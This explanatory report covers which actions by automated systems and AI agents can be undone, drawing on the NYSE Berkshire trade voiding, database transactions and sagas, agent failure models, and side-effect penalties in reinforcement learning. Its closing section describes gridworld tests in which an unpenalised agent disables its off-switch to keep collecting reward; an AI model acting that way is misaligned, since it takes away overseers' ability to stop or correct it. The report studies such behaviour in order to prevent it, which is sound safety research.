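# What can and cannot be rolled back when automated systems act in the world

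## What it means to undo an action

Undoing an action means removing its effects or making up for them. Computer programs now trade shares, move money, change records and send messages without a person checking each step, and some of those steps are mistakes. How much anyone can undo depends largely on where the effects have ended up.

On 3 June 2024, during a faulty software update, about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares went through at $185.10 each, though the shares had closed at $627,400 the Friday before. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) said it would void every Berkshire trade made between 9:50 and 9:51 that morning at or below $603,718.30, as Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke reported in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (2024). In its records, the exchange then treated those trades as if they had never happened.

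The other mistake is hypothetical, but it could happen in any office. A company asks an AI system to email a job offer to the successful applicant. The system picks the wrong address, and an unsuccessful applicant reads the offer. The company can write again to say that the offer was an error, but it cannot undo her having read it.

An exchange is a marketplace that matches orders to buy with orders to sell. More than a dozen exchanges handle US shares, and shared data feeds send their quotes and trades round the world. An exchange records the buyer, the seller and the share as entries. A closed ledger is a set of records in which every effect of a transaction is an entry that one authority can find and change. Voiding a trade, which traders call "busting" it, is a correction to that ledger.

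*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a large language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step plans, with effects that others can observe. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by this definition. An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to an outside program or service, such as a request to read a file, delete a row or send a message. Once the program or service carries out the request, the effect may be in a system that neither the agent nor its owner controls.

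### Stopping, correcting and undoing

Stopping a system, correcting it and undoing what it has done are separate jobs, and all three happened on 3 June 2024. NYSE halted trading in Berkshire, so no more shares changed hands at $185. The operators of the data feed fixed the fault by going back to an earlier version of their software. Neither step reversed the trades already made. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024), a letter to the US securities regulator from the chief executive of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, reports that NYSE voided those trades only near 4 pm, several hours after trading had resumed.

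Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans* (2016) distinguishes shutting down an AI from aborting its plan. In its example, an AI is told to paint a car pink and sets about it by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button would stop the AI but leave the machines running. An abort button would work only if the AI had planned for it before starting, by designing the machines so that one instruction, at any moment, would make all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves with little further effect on the world.

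The EU's AI Act also lists reversing an output and stopping the system separately. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Another point covers interrupting the system with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't define what reversing an output requires once someone outside has acted on it.

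Correcting a system can be mistaken for undoing its actions, because engineers call both rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a recovery procedure for agents that change their own setup. The procedure restores the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions and, if an update has altered the agent's memory, a saved copy of that memory. It does not reverse a payment that the agent made in the meantime. For writes to outside systems, the paper prescribes compensating transactions and an incident process, and it advises operators, before enabling the update, to identify any effects that cannot be reversed.

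Zhai and colleagues formally split an agent's state into an epistemic part (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) and a world part (the changes it has made outside itself). Cutting the agent's context back to an earlier point always restores the epistemic part, but the world part can be restored only to the extent that the agent's particular actions can be reversed.

Research on agents has mostly not addressed how to undo their effects in the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works, of which 27 expose any rollback mechanism, and that count combines three operations that work differently. Two well-known agent benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent took the correct action but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

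Undoing what a system has already done is the subject from here on.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. Compensation is a further action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. A refund is compensation because the bank statement still shows both payments, and the customer was without the money for the days between them.

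In the notation of Zhai and colleagues, an action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

which means that doing *a* and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing at all. Creating a file and deleting it again is their example. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action leaves the world in a state acceptable under what the user now wants. The traveller who cancels a ticket and pays a fee has no ticket, as before, and slightly less money.

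A conflict with a compensable action therefore always causes some loss, and Zhai and colleagues stress that even a cleverer agent cannot avoid it once it has acted. The proof is short because the result nearly restates the definitions. In practice, improvement has to come from the tools, such as a booking service that offers cancellation, or from delaying the step.

*POLAR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls for risk, gives the same distinction numerical scores. An exact inverse scores *w*, the full weight the system assigns to that way of undoing the action. A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss that remains after compensation. If *w* is 1 and the loss is 0.2, the compensating action scores 0.8. An inverse that works only within some bound scores *w* while the bound holds and 0 afterwards, much like a shop's thirty-day return policy.

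Undoing an action can burden the people who have to carry it out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes shared systems for voiding or undoing what agents do, predicts resistance from those who would have to operate them. For example, an online merchant would find it hard to predict demand if customers' agents reversed orders at widely varying rates. The paper also warns of a moral hazard, because developers and users may supervise their agents less if mistakes are easy to reverse. It suggests insurance premiums or deductibles to counter this. It finds no way to undo physical harm, such as an injury from a robot that an agent controls, and suggests prevention or compensation instead.

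### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what exact restoration requires:

- the prior state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
- the actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

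An action can be undone only if it meets all of these requirements. A complete log of what an agent did may meet the requirement for a record without giving anyone the power to change anything or preventing outsiders from noticing what happened.

NYSE's records let it pick out the bad Berkshire trades by minute and price. The exchange also had the authority to void them by its own decision, while the buyers and sellers had no comparable power. Pringle (2024), in *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett’s Berkshire Hathaway shares*, reported that the ruling could not be appealed.

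The trouble lies with outsiders who reacted to the $185 price, which had gone out on the public feed. By Galik's account, news of it spread quickly on social media. While trading was suspended, retail customers placed orders to buy at the market price, presumably expecting to pay about $185. Trading resumed at 11:35 at $648,000, and within 98 seconds the share had reached $741,971.39. Many of those customers bought as the price rose, some at the peak. The share closed that day at $631,110.

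Galik argues that much of this buying might not have happened if NYSE had voided the low-priced trades before it reopened the stock, since $185 was still the last published price. His claim can't be tested, and his firm lost money that day. The firm petitioned to have the high-priced trades voided as well. NYSE and the other exchanges declined because the prices were within the limits then in force. According to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024), the broker then took over a substantial portion of the trades from its customers and lost about $48 million, some of it on related hedges. NYSE rejected all of its claims for compensation.

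The exchange could restore its own entries for the dozen trades at $185.10, but the purchases that followed stood. The only remedy for those purchases was compensation, which moved the loss from the customers to their broker.

The job offer fails more plainly. The company has a record of how things stood before the message and can correct its own files. It can also delete its copy of the email, but it has no authority over the applicant's copy, which is in an account she controls. She has also read the email. If she has since resigned from her job or turned down another offer, a correction comes too late, and her old employer may already have hired someone else.

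### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into a scale for rating tool calls before an agent makes them. The everyday examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Looking up a bank balance | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private document that has a saved earlier version | Act, then notify |
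| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Removing a colleague's access, which an administrator must then grant again | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Emailing a confidential letter to a stranger | Never act without authorisation |

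An action with several effects gets the rating of its worst effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. The rating also depends on the details of the request and on who would have to do the recovering. A trader who makes a mistaken purchase needs the exchange to step in, so the trade is R3 for him. For the exchange, the same trade looks like R1 if we ignore everyone who saw the price.

The scheme does not settle whether to leave them aside. Waghmare and Sufi rate an intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. If a change only happens to notify outsiders, they rate it by how recoverable the change itself is. They accept that the boundary between these cases needs clearer guidance. The $185 price would probably count as incidental because it was a by-product of the trade, but people still acted on it.

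Zhai and colleagues use four classes and count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. Both sides agree that the message stays delivered, but they differ over who must be satisfied. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the result is acceptable to the user who gave the agent its task. By that test, a correction may be enough for the company that sent the stray job offer, even though the applicant had resigned because of the offer. *POLAR* is closer to Waghmare and Sufi, since it gives external side effects a score of zero.

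The five classes were proposed in a research preprint of 17 November 2026 by two people at one company in Singapore, and they are not an established standard. When Sufi reviewed a selection of tools from the scheme's own registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels. He kept 28 of the 34 "no effect" labels and 30 of the 34 "irreversible" ones, but only one of the 31 "restorable" labels, moving the rest of those tools to a more cautious class. The preprint does not present the exercise as independent validation, but the results suggest that people will agree more easily on what is harmless or final than on how much recovery is possible in between.

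### Reversibility and severity

How easily an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does. Bank payments are among the easier things to reverse, since banks keep full records and have procedures for returning money. On 23 April 2021, the payments company ACI Worldwide tested its software with real customer data instead of dummy data. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), the company initiated more than 1.4 million erroneous payment entries, worth over $2.3 billion in total, affecting 478,568 consumer bank accounts.

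ACI offset most of the transactions before any money left the accounts, according to *CFPB Slaps Mortgage Payments Processor with $25 Million Penalty*, a summary of the case by the law firm Shipkevich PLLC. Money did leave other accounts. Kiplinger's *Mortgage Nightmare* reports that more than 7,300 customers saw their balances fall by over $10,000. In 2023 the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, said that the borrowers' accounts were in order but that ACI had exposed homeowners to overdraft and insufficient-funds fees. A person whose rent was due that weekend could have lost much more than a fee, even though the bank later corrected the debit.

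Many irreversible acts do not matter. An agent that sends a thank-you note to the wrong colleague cannot take it back, but is unlikely to need to. A company that applied only the suggested rules could hold up the note while allowing a large refundable payment within the agent's budget. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity or field-specific limits.

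Under the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, an impact on human rights can be severe because of its scale, its scope or its irremediability, and any one of these is enough. Scale is the gravity of the impact, and scope is the number of people it could reach. An impact that is easy to remedy can therefore still be severe. Remediability depends on how easily the people affected could return to their earlier enjoyment of the right. Correcting a bank balance would not be enough for someone who had lost her home in the meantime.

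## Database theory: how computers undo work, and where that ends

Much of the theory of undoing comes from work on databases, the programs that store records such as bank balances and hotel bookings. A database can reverse a half-finished job and restore its records exactly, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions no longer hold once the job has affected something outside those records. Computer scientists had described this limit by 1980.

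### The transaction and its log

A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect either all together or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) takes the idea from contract law, where a deal binds every party or nobody. A transaction commits when it finishes successfully, making its changes permanent, and aborts if it fails, so that none of its changes remain.

Suppose a bank moves £100 from Ann's account, which holds £500, to Ben's, which holds £200. The transaction consists of a debit and a credit. If the computer crashes between the two, Ann has lost £100 and Ben has gained nothing. The database guards against this with a transaction log. Each entry records the transaction's name, the item changed, and its old and new values.

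| Step | What happens | Ann's balance | Ben's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log entry: transfer 1 begins | £500 | £200 |
| 2 | Log entry: transfer 1, Ann's account, old value £500, new value £400 | £500 | £200 |
| 3 | The database changes Ann's balance | £400 | £200 |
| 4 | The computer crashes | £400 | £200 |
| 5 | After the restart, the database finds no commit entry for transfer 1 and writes the old value back | £500 | £200 |

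With more changes to reverse, the database would work backwards from the latest entry to the earliest.

Step 2 has to come before step 3. Gray (1980), in *A Transaction Model*, describes this rule as the write-ahead log protocol. The system must save what it needs to undo a change, in storage that survives a crash, before it makes the change. If it changed the balance first and then crashed, no record of the £500 would remain. A crash between steps 2 and 3 does no harm, because the undo pass then writes £500 over £500. A second crash during recovery is also harmless, because the database can run the pass again.

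The database can also use the log to finish a transfer if the computer crashes after writing the commit entry but before both new balances have reached the disk. It takes the new balances from the log and writes them to the disk.

All this applies to unfinished work. Suppose instead that the transfer commits, and Ann realises the next day that she meant to pay someone else. The log still records the £500 transfer, but she and Ben may both have used their accounts since. Under Gray's rules, only a further transaction can now alter the effects of the first. Long before computers, accountants likewise left the wrong entry in the books and added another to compensate. An AI agent's mistake will often be of this kind, because the database commits what the agent asked for and nobody notices the problem until later.

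### What the guarantee rests on

A database can undo a transaction exactly only if every change goes through the database, so that the log records it, and nobody acts on the transaction's results before it commits.

Gray illustrates the first condition with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string as he entered the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log of his route that let him reverse his entry, but it could not undo his killing of the Minotaur along the way.

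An agent may also rely on facts that the database doesn't manage. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, then reasons for some seconds before placing an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate during those seconds, the reason for placing the order may no longer hold. The database can still commit the order without error because it fits the other records.

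Breaking the second condition causes a chain of forced reversals. Suppose Ben can see and spend the £100 before the transfer commits. He now has £300 and pays £250 in rent to his landlady, who uses it to pay a plumber. Then Ann's transfer aborts. The database has to take £100 back from Ben, but he has only £50 left, so it would have to reverse the rent, and perhaps the plumber's payment too. Both payments have committed, so the database can no longer undo them.

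Databases usually avoid this by locking. Ben's account stays locked until the transfer commits, and his rent payment waits. Gray also describes an alternative that Davies and Bjork proposed in the early 1970s, a ledger recording which transactions had used which values. If a value turned out to be wrong, the system could follow these records to pass the correction on to everyone who had relied on it. The bookkeeping and likely slowness put off most people who looked at the idea, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency records grow exponentially.

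Locks suit short transactions. In 1981, according to Gray, even the largest banks and airlines had only about 100 transactions active at any moment, each lasting a second or two. Insurance claims and travel bookings can take weeks. If they held locks for that long, transactions would often deadlock, meaning they would wait for one another in a circle. Gray says the frequency of deadlock rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so transactions twice as large would deadlock sixteen times as often.

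For long jobs, Gray proposed letting other people see unfinished work and accepting a weaker guarantee. Undoing a job then has to preserve any changes made after it. Suppose a £100 transfer reduces Ann's balance from £500 to £400, she pays in £50, and the transfer aborts. Restoring the old balance of £500 would erase her deposit. If the log records "minus £100" instead of the two balances, the database can add £100 to the current balance and reach the correct total of £550. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Gray wrote that no one knew how far the method would generalise. It would help little with a paragraph that two people had rewritten in turn.

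### Actions with no undo

Gray sorts actions into three classes:

- unprotected actions, which the system need not undo, such as writing to a temporary file;
- protected actions, which the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts, such as changing a balance;
- real actions, which no one can undo once they have happened, such as paying out cash or moving an aircraft's wing flaps.

He counts committing a transaction as a real action too.

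By February 1980, before the 1981 paper, Gray had already distinguished "real" entities from the ones a system can change back. His example was a $100 bill, a piece of paper that is beyond the system's control once a transaction has given it away. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he gave two more examples, a hole drilled in metal and a fired missile, and said such actions could only be "compensated".

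A system can't reverse a real action, so it has to postpone it. Gray's 1980 model divides a transaction into a prelude, in which the system can undo every step, and a commitment, which begins with the first step that has no undo. When a program requests a real action during the prelude, the system only adds it to a list. A cash machine built this way would debit the account, record in storage that survives a crash that it must pay out £100, and only then release the money. If the customer cancels before the commit, no cash has been paid out and the system can undo the debit.

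The machine could still crash after paying out but before marking the action as done. Gray points out that the system then cannot determine at restart whether the last action on the list took place. His remedy is to make the action safe to repeat. For example, messages between computers carry sequence numbers so that a receiver can detect a second copy and discard it. A cash dispenser would need something equivalent, such as its own count of the notes that have left the drawer.

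### Certainty before sending

A closely related difficulty is known in crash recovery research as the output commit problem. It concerns programs that recover from a crash by returning to an earlier snapshot and repeating the work done since.

Suppose a program that calculates refunds saves a snapshot at 10:00. At 10:07 it emails a customer that she will receive £40. At 10:08 it crashes and restarts from the snapshot, which contains no record of the email. If the program repeats its work exactly, the worst result is a second copy of the same message. But if information reaches it in a different order, it may calculate £25 instead, leaving the customer with an email that matches nothing in the company's records.

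Recovery can take the program back to 10:00, but it can't take the customer back. So before the program sends a message outside, it must save enough data to recover, after any later crash, to a state in which the message has been sent. It can save a new snapshot or a log of every input since the last snapshot. Either way, the program can't send the message until the save is complete, so a program that sends many messages will wait often.

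Software built on language models makes the problem worse, because the same request can produce a different answer each time. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) note in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that repeating such an operation may cause a different effect instead of a duplicate. A log for an agent would therefore need to record the model's output as well as the request that led to it.

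A complete solution to the output commit problem guarantees that the sender's records will always agree with the messages it sent, but a message may still be wrong. For example, the system could email a job offer to the wrong applicant.

### Sagas

Gray chose a travel agency to show where ordinary transactions fail. The agency deals with an airline, a car rental company and a hotel. Each treats its own booking as a complete transaction, while the customer thinks of the whole trip as one. If she cancels, the agency can't abort the airline's transaction, which committed days ago. It has to request a cancellation, which is a new transaction.

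Gray proposed that each step, as it completes, should record the name and details of the transaction that would compensate for it. The system keeps these records in a log and runs the compensating transactions if the larger job fails. As a last resort, a compensating transaction might just send a person a request for help.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this kind of arrangement its usual name in their 1987 paper *Sagas*, and some agent systems now use it. A saga is a series of steps T1, T2, … Tn, each of which commits separately. Each step that might need reversing has a compensation, C1, C2 and so on. If everything succeeds, the sequence is

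T1, T2, … Tn

If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T1, T2, … Tj, Cj, … C2, C1

Computers undo steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A traveller, for example, would want to cancel the taxi to the hotel before cancelling the hotel.

A saga guarantees that one of these sequences runs to its end, as long as the compensations themselves succeed. It doesn't guarantee that the final state matches the original, since a compensation may leave a fee or a lost deposit. It also doesn't hide unfinished work, so other people can see the hotel booking and act on it before the system cancels it. Gray had accepted the same weakness in his own proposal, where the system either completes the job or compensates for it, but outsiders can see the stages in between.

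Trofimov and Novikov give an example of a saga that runs properly and still loses money. An agent with a €1,500 budget for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip and runs the compensations. The hotel booking can be cancelled, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900 even though neither company made an error.

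The agent could have saved the money by booking the hotel first, looking up the price of the flight, and cancelling the hotel when it found that the total was too high. The practical rule, which follows from Gray's treatment of real actions, is to leave the step with no compensation until last, when nothing after it can fail. This doesn't help if the hotel is also non-refundable. The agent could check both prices in advance, but it would still have to buy one before the other, and the second might sell out in between.

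### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

Gray's travel agency knows the procedure for cancelling an airline booking. An agent may use tools from dozens of companies and have little information about any of them. Trofimov and Novikov describe what can go wrong when an agent uses such tools. They call the agent's whole task, such as booking a trip, a workflow.

Their model is a history that records what happened in the world separately from what the agent's software has observed. The first part covers which attempts the agent made, which effects followed, and which outsiders reacted. The second lists each attempt as "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". An effect survives if it happened and nothing has neutralised it. An anomaly is a pattern in which the surviving effects don't match how the workflow ended, or in which the software took a step that risked such a mismatch.

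| Family | Anomaly | Example | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice after missing the first confirmation | A way for the service to recognise a repeated request |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent closes an order as paid, but no payment happened | A reliable answer about the outcome |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it paid | Finding out before compensating |
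| Workflow | Residue | The agent abandons a trip, but the flight remains | Compensation that works, or not buying yet |
| Workflow | Premature release | An offer letter goes out before approval, and the manager then refuses | A preview, or a hold on the letter |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the same task then gives up | Tracking what depends on what, and waiting |
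| Interaction | Conflicting release | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file | Someone to put the changes in order |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

The families of anomalies follow from the model's structure. Uncertainty anomalies correspond to the three risky things an agent can do when it doesn't know an action's outcome: retry, continue, or compensate. Workflow anomalies concern whether an effect survives, when it appears, and what depends on it. Interaction anomalies involve another automated task or an outside observer.

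Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but have not proved, that every loss of control their model can represent belongs to one of these families. The model leaves out several common failures, including planning errors, such as an agent booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools that their developers have wrongly labelled reversible. The misdirected job offer would therefore count as an anomaly only once the company withdrew it and the applicant's resignation stood.

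### Why an outcome can stay unknown

An agent sends a payment service a request to pay an invoice, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may never have reached the service, or the service may have made the payment and the reply was lost. The agent's software has the same information in both cases, so it can't determine whether the invoice was paid.

Trofimov and Novikov treat a refund request at this point as an anomaly, even if the payment did go through and a refund was the right result, because the agent would have been guessing the outcome. A refund tool that first checks whether the payment went through, and refunds it only if it did, involves no guessing.

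Databases face the same uncertainty, but only temporarily. When one transaction spans several databases, they commit in two phases, which Gray compares to a wedding. A coordinating program first asks each database whether it is ready, as a minister asks the couple. A database that answers yes can no longer abort on its own. If all answer yes, the coordinator announces the commit; otherwise, the transaction aborts. If a database crashes after answering yes and restarts without a record of the final decision, it obtains the decision through a recovery procedure that all the participants share.

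An outside service normally has no such procedure in common with the agent. The answer may be in the service's records, but the agent can't get it unless the service offers a way. Trofimov and Novikov list four:

- an acknowledgement that survives crashes and lost connections;
- a place to look up the status of a request;
- a safe way to repeat the request, usually with an identifier that lets the service recognise the second copy;
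- a compensation tool that checks the original outcome for itself.

Partial fixes can shift the uncertainty to another step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In November 2025 its developers added an experimental feature that gives the agent a reference number for checking the progress of a long-running request. If the connection drops before the number arrives, the agent can't tell whether the request has started. MCP also lets a developer label a tool as safe to repeat, but the label does not supply an identifier for recognising a repeated request.

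### Residue, premature release and phantom compensation

Residue is what remains when a workflow aborts and one of its effects survives. The effect may have no compensation, the system may have failed to run the compensation, or the compensation may have been incomplete. The non-refundable flight has no effective compensation. A ticket with a €50 cancellation fee is less clear, because someone has to decide whether cancelling at a loss of €50 counts as neutralising the purchase. Trofimov and Novikov want services to state in advance what counts as a successful compensation, whereas Zhai and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who could disagree with the service.

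Sagas are a response to residue, and they work only as well as their compensations do. Trofimov and Novikov call a system "compensation-safe" if it rules out residue, assuming that every compensation is correct and succeeds. That is a strong assumption, because compensations can fail too. A refund request, for example, is itself a call to an outside service. If it timed out, the agent would not know whether the refund went through.

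Premature release concerns timing. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent sends a job offer while approval is pending, and the manager then refuses. The release was premature whether or not the company can withdraw the letter. They don't treat early release as wrong in every system, because a compensation-safe system may act first and compensate later, which could be reasonable for a refundable hotel room. A stricter system would prepare the letter but withhold it (staging), or make a provisional booking that lapses unless someone confirms it (a hold).

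Waiting helps only if the agent can find out what it needs without acting. An agent can read an airline's price quote without buying anything, and two quotes would have revealed the €1,600 total before either booking. But an agent that negotiates on someone's behalf can't learn how the other side will respond to an offer without making one. For such tasks, Trofimov and Novikov accept that acting first and compensating later may be the best protection available.

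Phantom compensation can occur even when the compensation works perfectly. An agent sends a supplier an offer to buy parts. The supplier orders steel to make them. The agent then withdraws the offer, and the withdrawal is valid, so the offer no longer binds anyone. But the supplier has still bought the steel. In the notation of the model, *e* is the offer and *x* is the purchase of steel:

*x* depends on *e*; the agent neutralises *e*; *x* survives

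None of the agent's attempts produced *x*, so its log contains nothing to reverse. Phantom compensation differs in this way from contaminated speculation, where the same system sent both the room booking and the invitations and could at least send a correction to everyone on the list. The agent may not even be able to see the supplier's reaction. The supplier might be another automated system, which could react within seconds and trigger further orders of its own.

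NYSE voided the Berkshire Hathaway trades at $185.10, but other purchases of the stock stood. If Galik is right that the published price prompted those purchases, they would be another case.

Better compensation would not have helped the supplier. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection is to control whether and when outsiders can see an effect. They compared six systems designed to make agents' actions safer or easier to reverse, and none of them controlled outsiders' reactions.

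The model doesn't measure how serious each anomaly is. It counts one phantom compensation whether a supplier spent two minutes reading a withdrawn offer or hired ten people because of it. Trofimov and Novikov leave measuring this to future work.

### Four limits on tools that hide their workings

Some of these anomalies would yield to better software on the agent's side. Others would not, however good the software, if all it can do is call a tool and read the reply. Trofimov and Novikov derive four limits of this kind:

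- If a service offers no reliable way to establish an outcome, no procedure can both finish the workflow after an ambiguous call and rule out the uncertainty anomalies and residue. Trying again risks a duplicate, carrying on risks a missing effect, and compensating risks a refund for nothing. Abandoning the task without compensating risks residue. Waiting avoids all of these, but the task may never finish.
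- If two agents make irreversible changes to the same thing, and the order of the changes matters, there is no general way to repair the conflict afterwards. Repair would mean undoing one change and applying it again in the right order. Someone has to control the order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has seen an effect and acted on it, withdrawing the effect does not withdraw the reaction.
- An agent can't make irreversible actions at several services happen together or not at all. If it buys two non-refundable tickets from two airlines, a crash after the first purchase can leave it with half a journey that it can neither complete nor cancel.

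Trofimov and Novikov present these as consequences of their definitions and have not yet published formal proofs. The limits on unknown outcomes and joint purchases are still well supported, because database researchers had studied the underlying problems for decades: how to make something happen exactly once over an unreliable connection, and how to get several parties to commit together.

These limits apply to tools as agents currently receive them, and some would disappear if the companies that provide the tools cooperated. A payment service could let agents look up a request. Two airlines could let an agent reserve a seat on each and then confirm both together, much as databases do in a two-phase commit. A shared file store could put changes in order before accepting them. But a company can only delay when outsiders see an effect and react to it. After that, whether the supplier can return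 the steel depends on the supplier and the steel merchant.

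## Decision theory and machine learning: avoiding steps that cannot be taken back

Even if an action cannot be undone, it may be possible to avoid it or delay it until more is known. Economists have worked out what such a delay is worth. Machine-learning researchers have tried to train agents to avoid irreversible actions, mostly in small simulated worlds.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, when better information may be available, whereas building now destroys the wilderness permanently. The chance to learn more before deciding gives waiting a value, which economists call option value, that a simple comparison of expected gains leaves out.

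Suppose a company can sign a contract that will either gain it £100 or lose it £80, with equal chances. Signing today is worth

½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = £10

If the company waits a week, at a cost of £5, it will learn which outcome to expect and will sign only in the good case. Waiting is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 = £45

By signing today, the company gives up £35.

The result changes if the company can cancel the contract. If a £10 fee would cancel a bad contract and avoid the whole loss, signing today would be worth £45, the same as waiting, since the company would pay the fee half the time. With a lower fee, it should sign at once. It should also sign at once if the week would bring no news, because waiting would then cost £5 with no benefit.

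The company in this example knows what each outcome is worth to it, but the designers of an AI agent often don't know in advance everything they would want it to leave alone.

### Keeping other states within reach

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that its designers define. If it is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and a vase is in the way, it will knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would need a separate one for every other object in the room.

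Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty that needs no such list. It uses the idea of a state, which is a full description of a small simulated world at one moment, such as the positions of the agent and a box. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ^*N*]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance does not matter, only whether the agent can get there.

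The penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability across all states, with states that have become easier to reach counted as zero. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β*d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

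One of the test worlds is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards.

Suppose, for illustration, that this world has ten states, all reachable at the start, and that γ is 1. After a push to the right, the agent can still reach eight states, so the penalty is 0.2. After a push into the corner, it can reach only three, so the penalty is 0.7. If β is 10, the agent loses 2 points for the push to the right and 7 for the push into the corner. If the longer route also loses it 2 points in extra moves, the agent loses 4 points to the extra moves and the penalty, compared with 7 to the penalty on the short route, so it does better by taking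 the longer route.

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, fails here. The agent can push the box back from the right, but that leaves the agent on the other side of the box. It can't restore the original arrangement exactly, so both routes get the maximum penalty. For the same reason, this penalty is no higher for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

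In the experiment, the agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. It pushed the box into the corner both without a penalty and with the simpler penalty. With relative reachability, it took the safe route almost every time. This result depends on choosing β well. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Designers don't have that measure outside an experiment, and if they did, they could use it as the reward.

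### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, instead of its ability to reach other states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions besides its real one. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

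where *Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to collect under extra goal *i* if it took that action, or did nothing, now. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, scaled to the total it could collect by doing nothing.

The extra goals can be random, because an action such as breaking a factory machine interferes with every goal that requires the machine. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals may well protect the goal its designers forgot to mention. In the tests, five random goals were enough to prevent most of the side effects.

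AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the agent is about to be switched off. It can collect no reward once it is off, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve under almost any goal. If AUP penalised only losses, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. Turner and colleagues tested this and four other situations.

| Gridworld | Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
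|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

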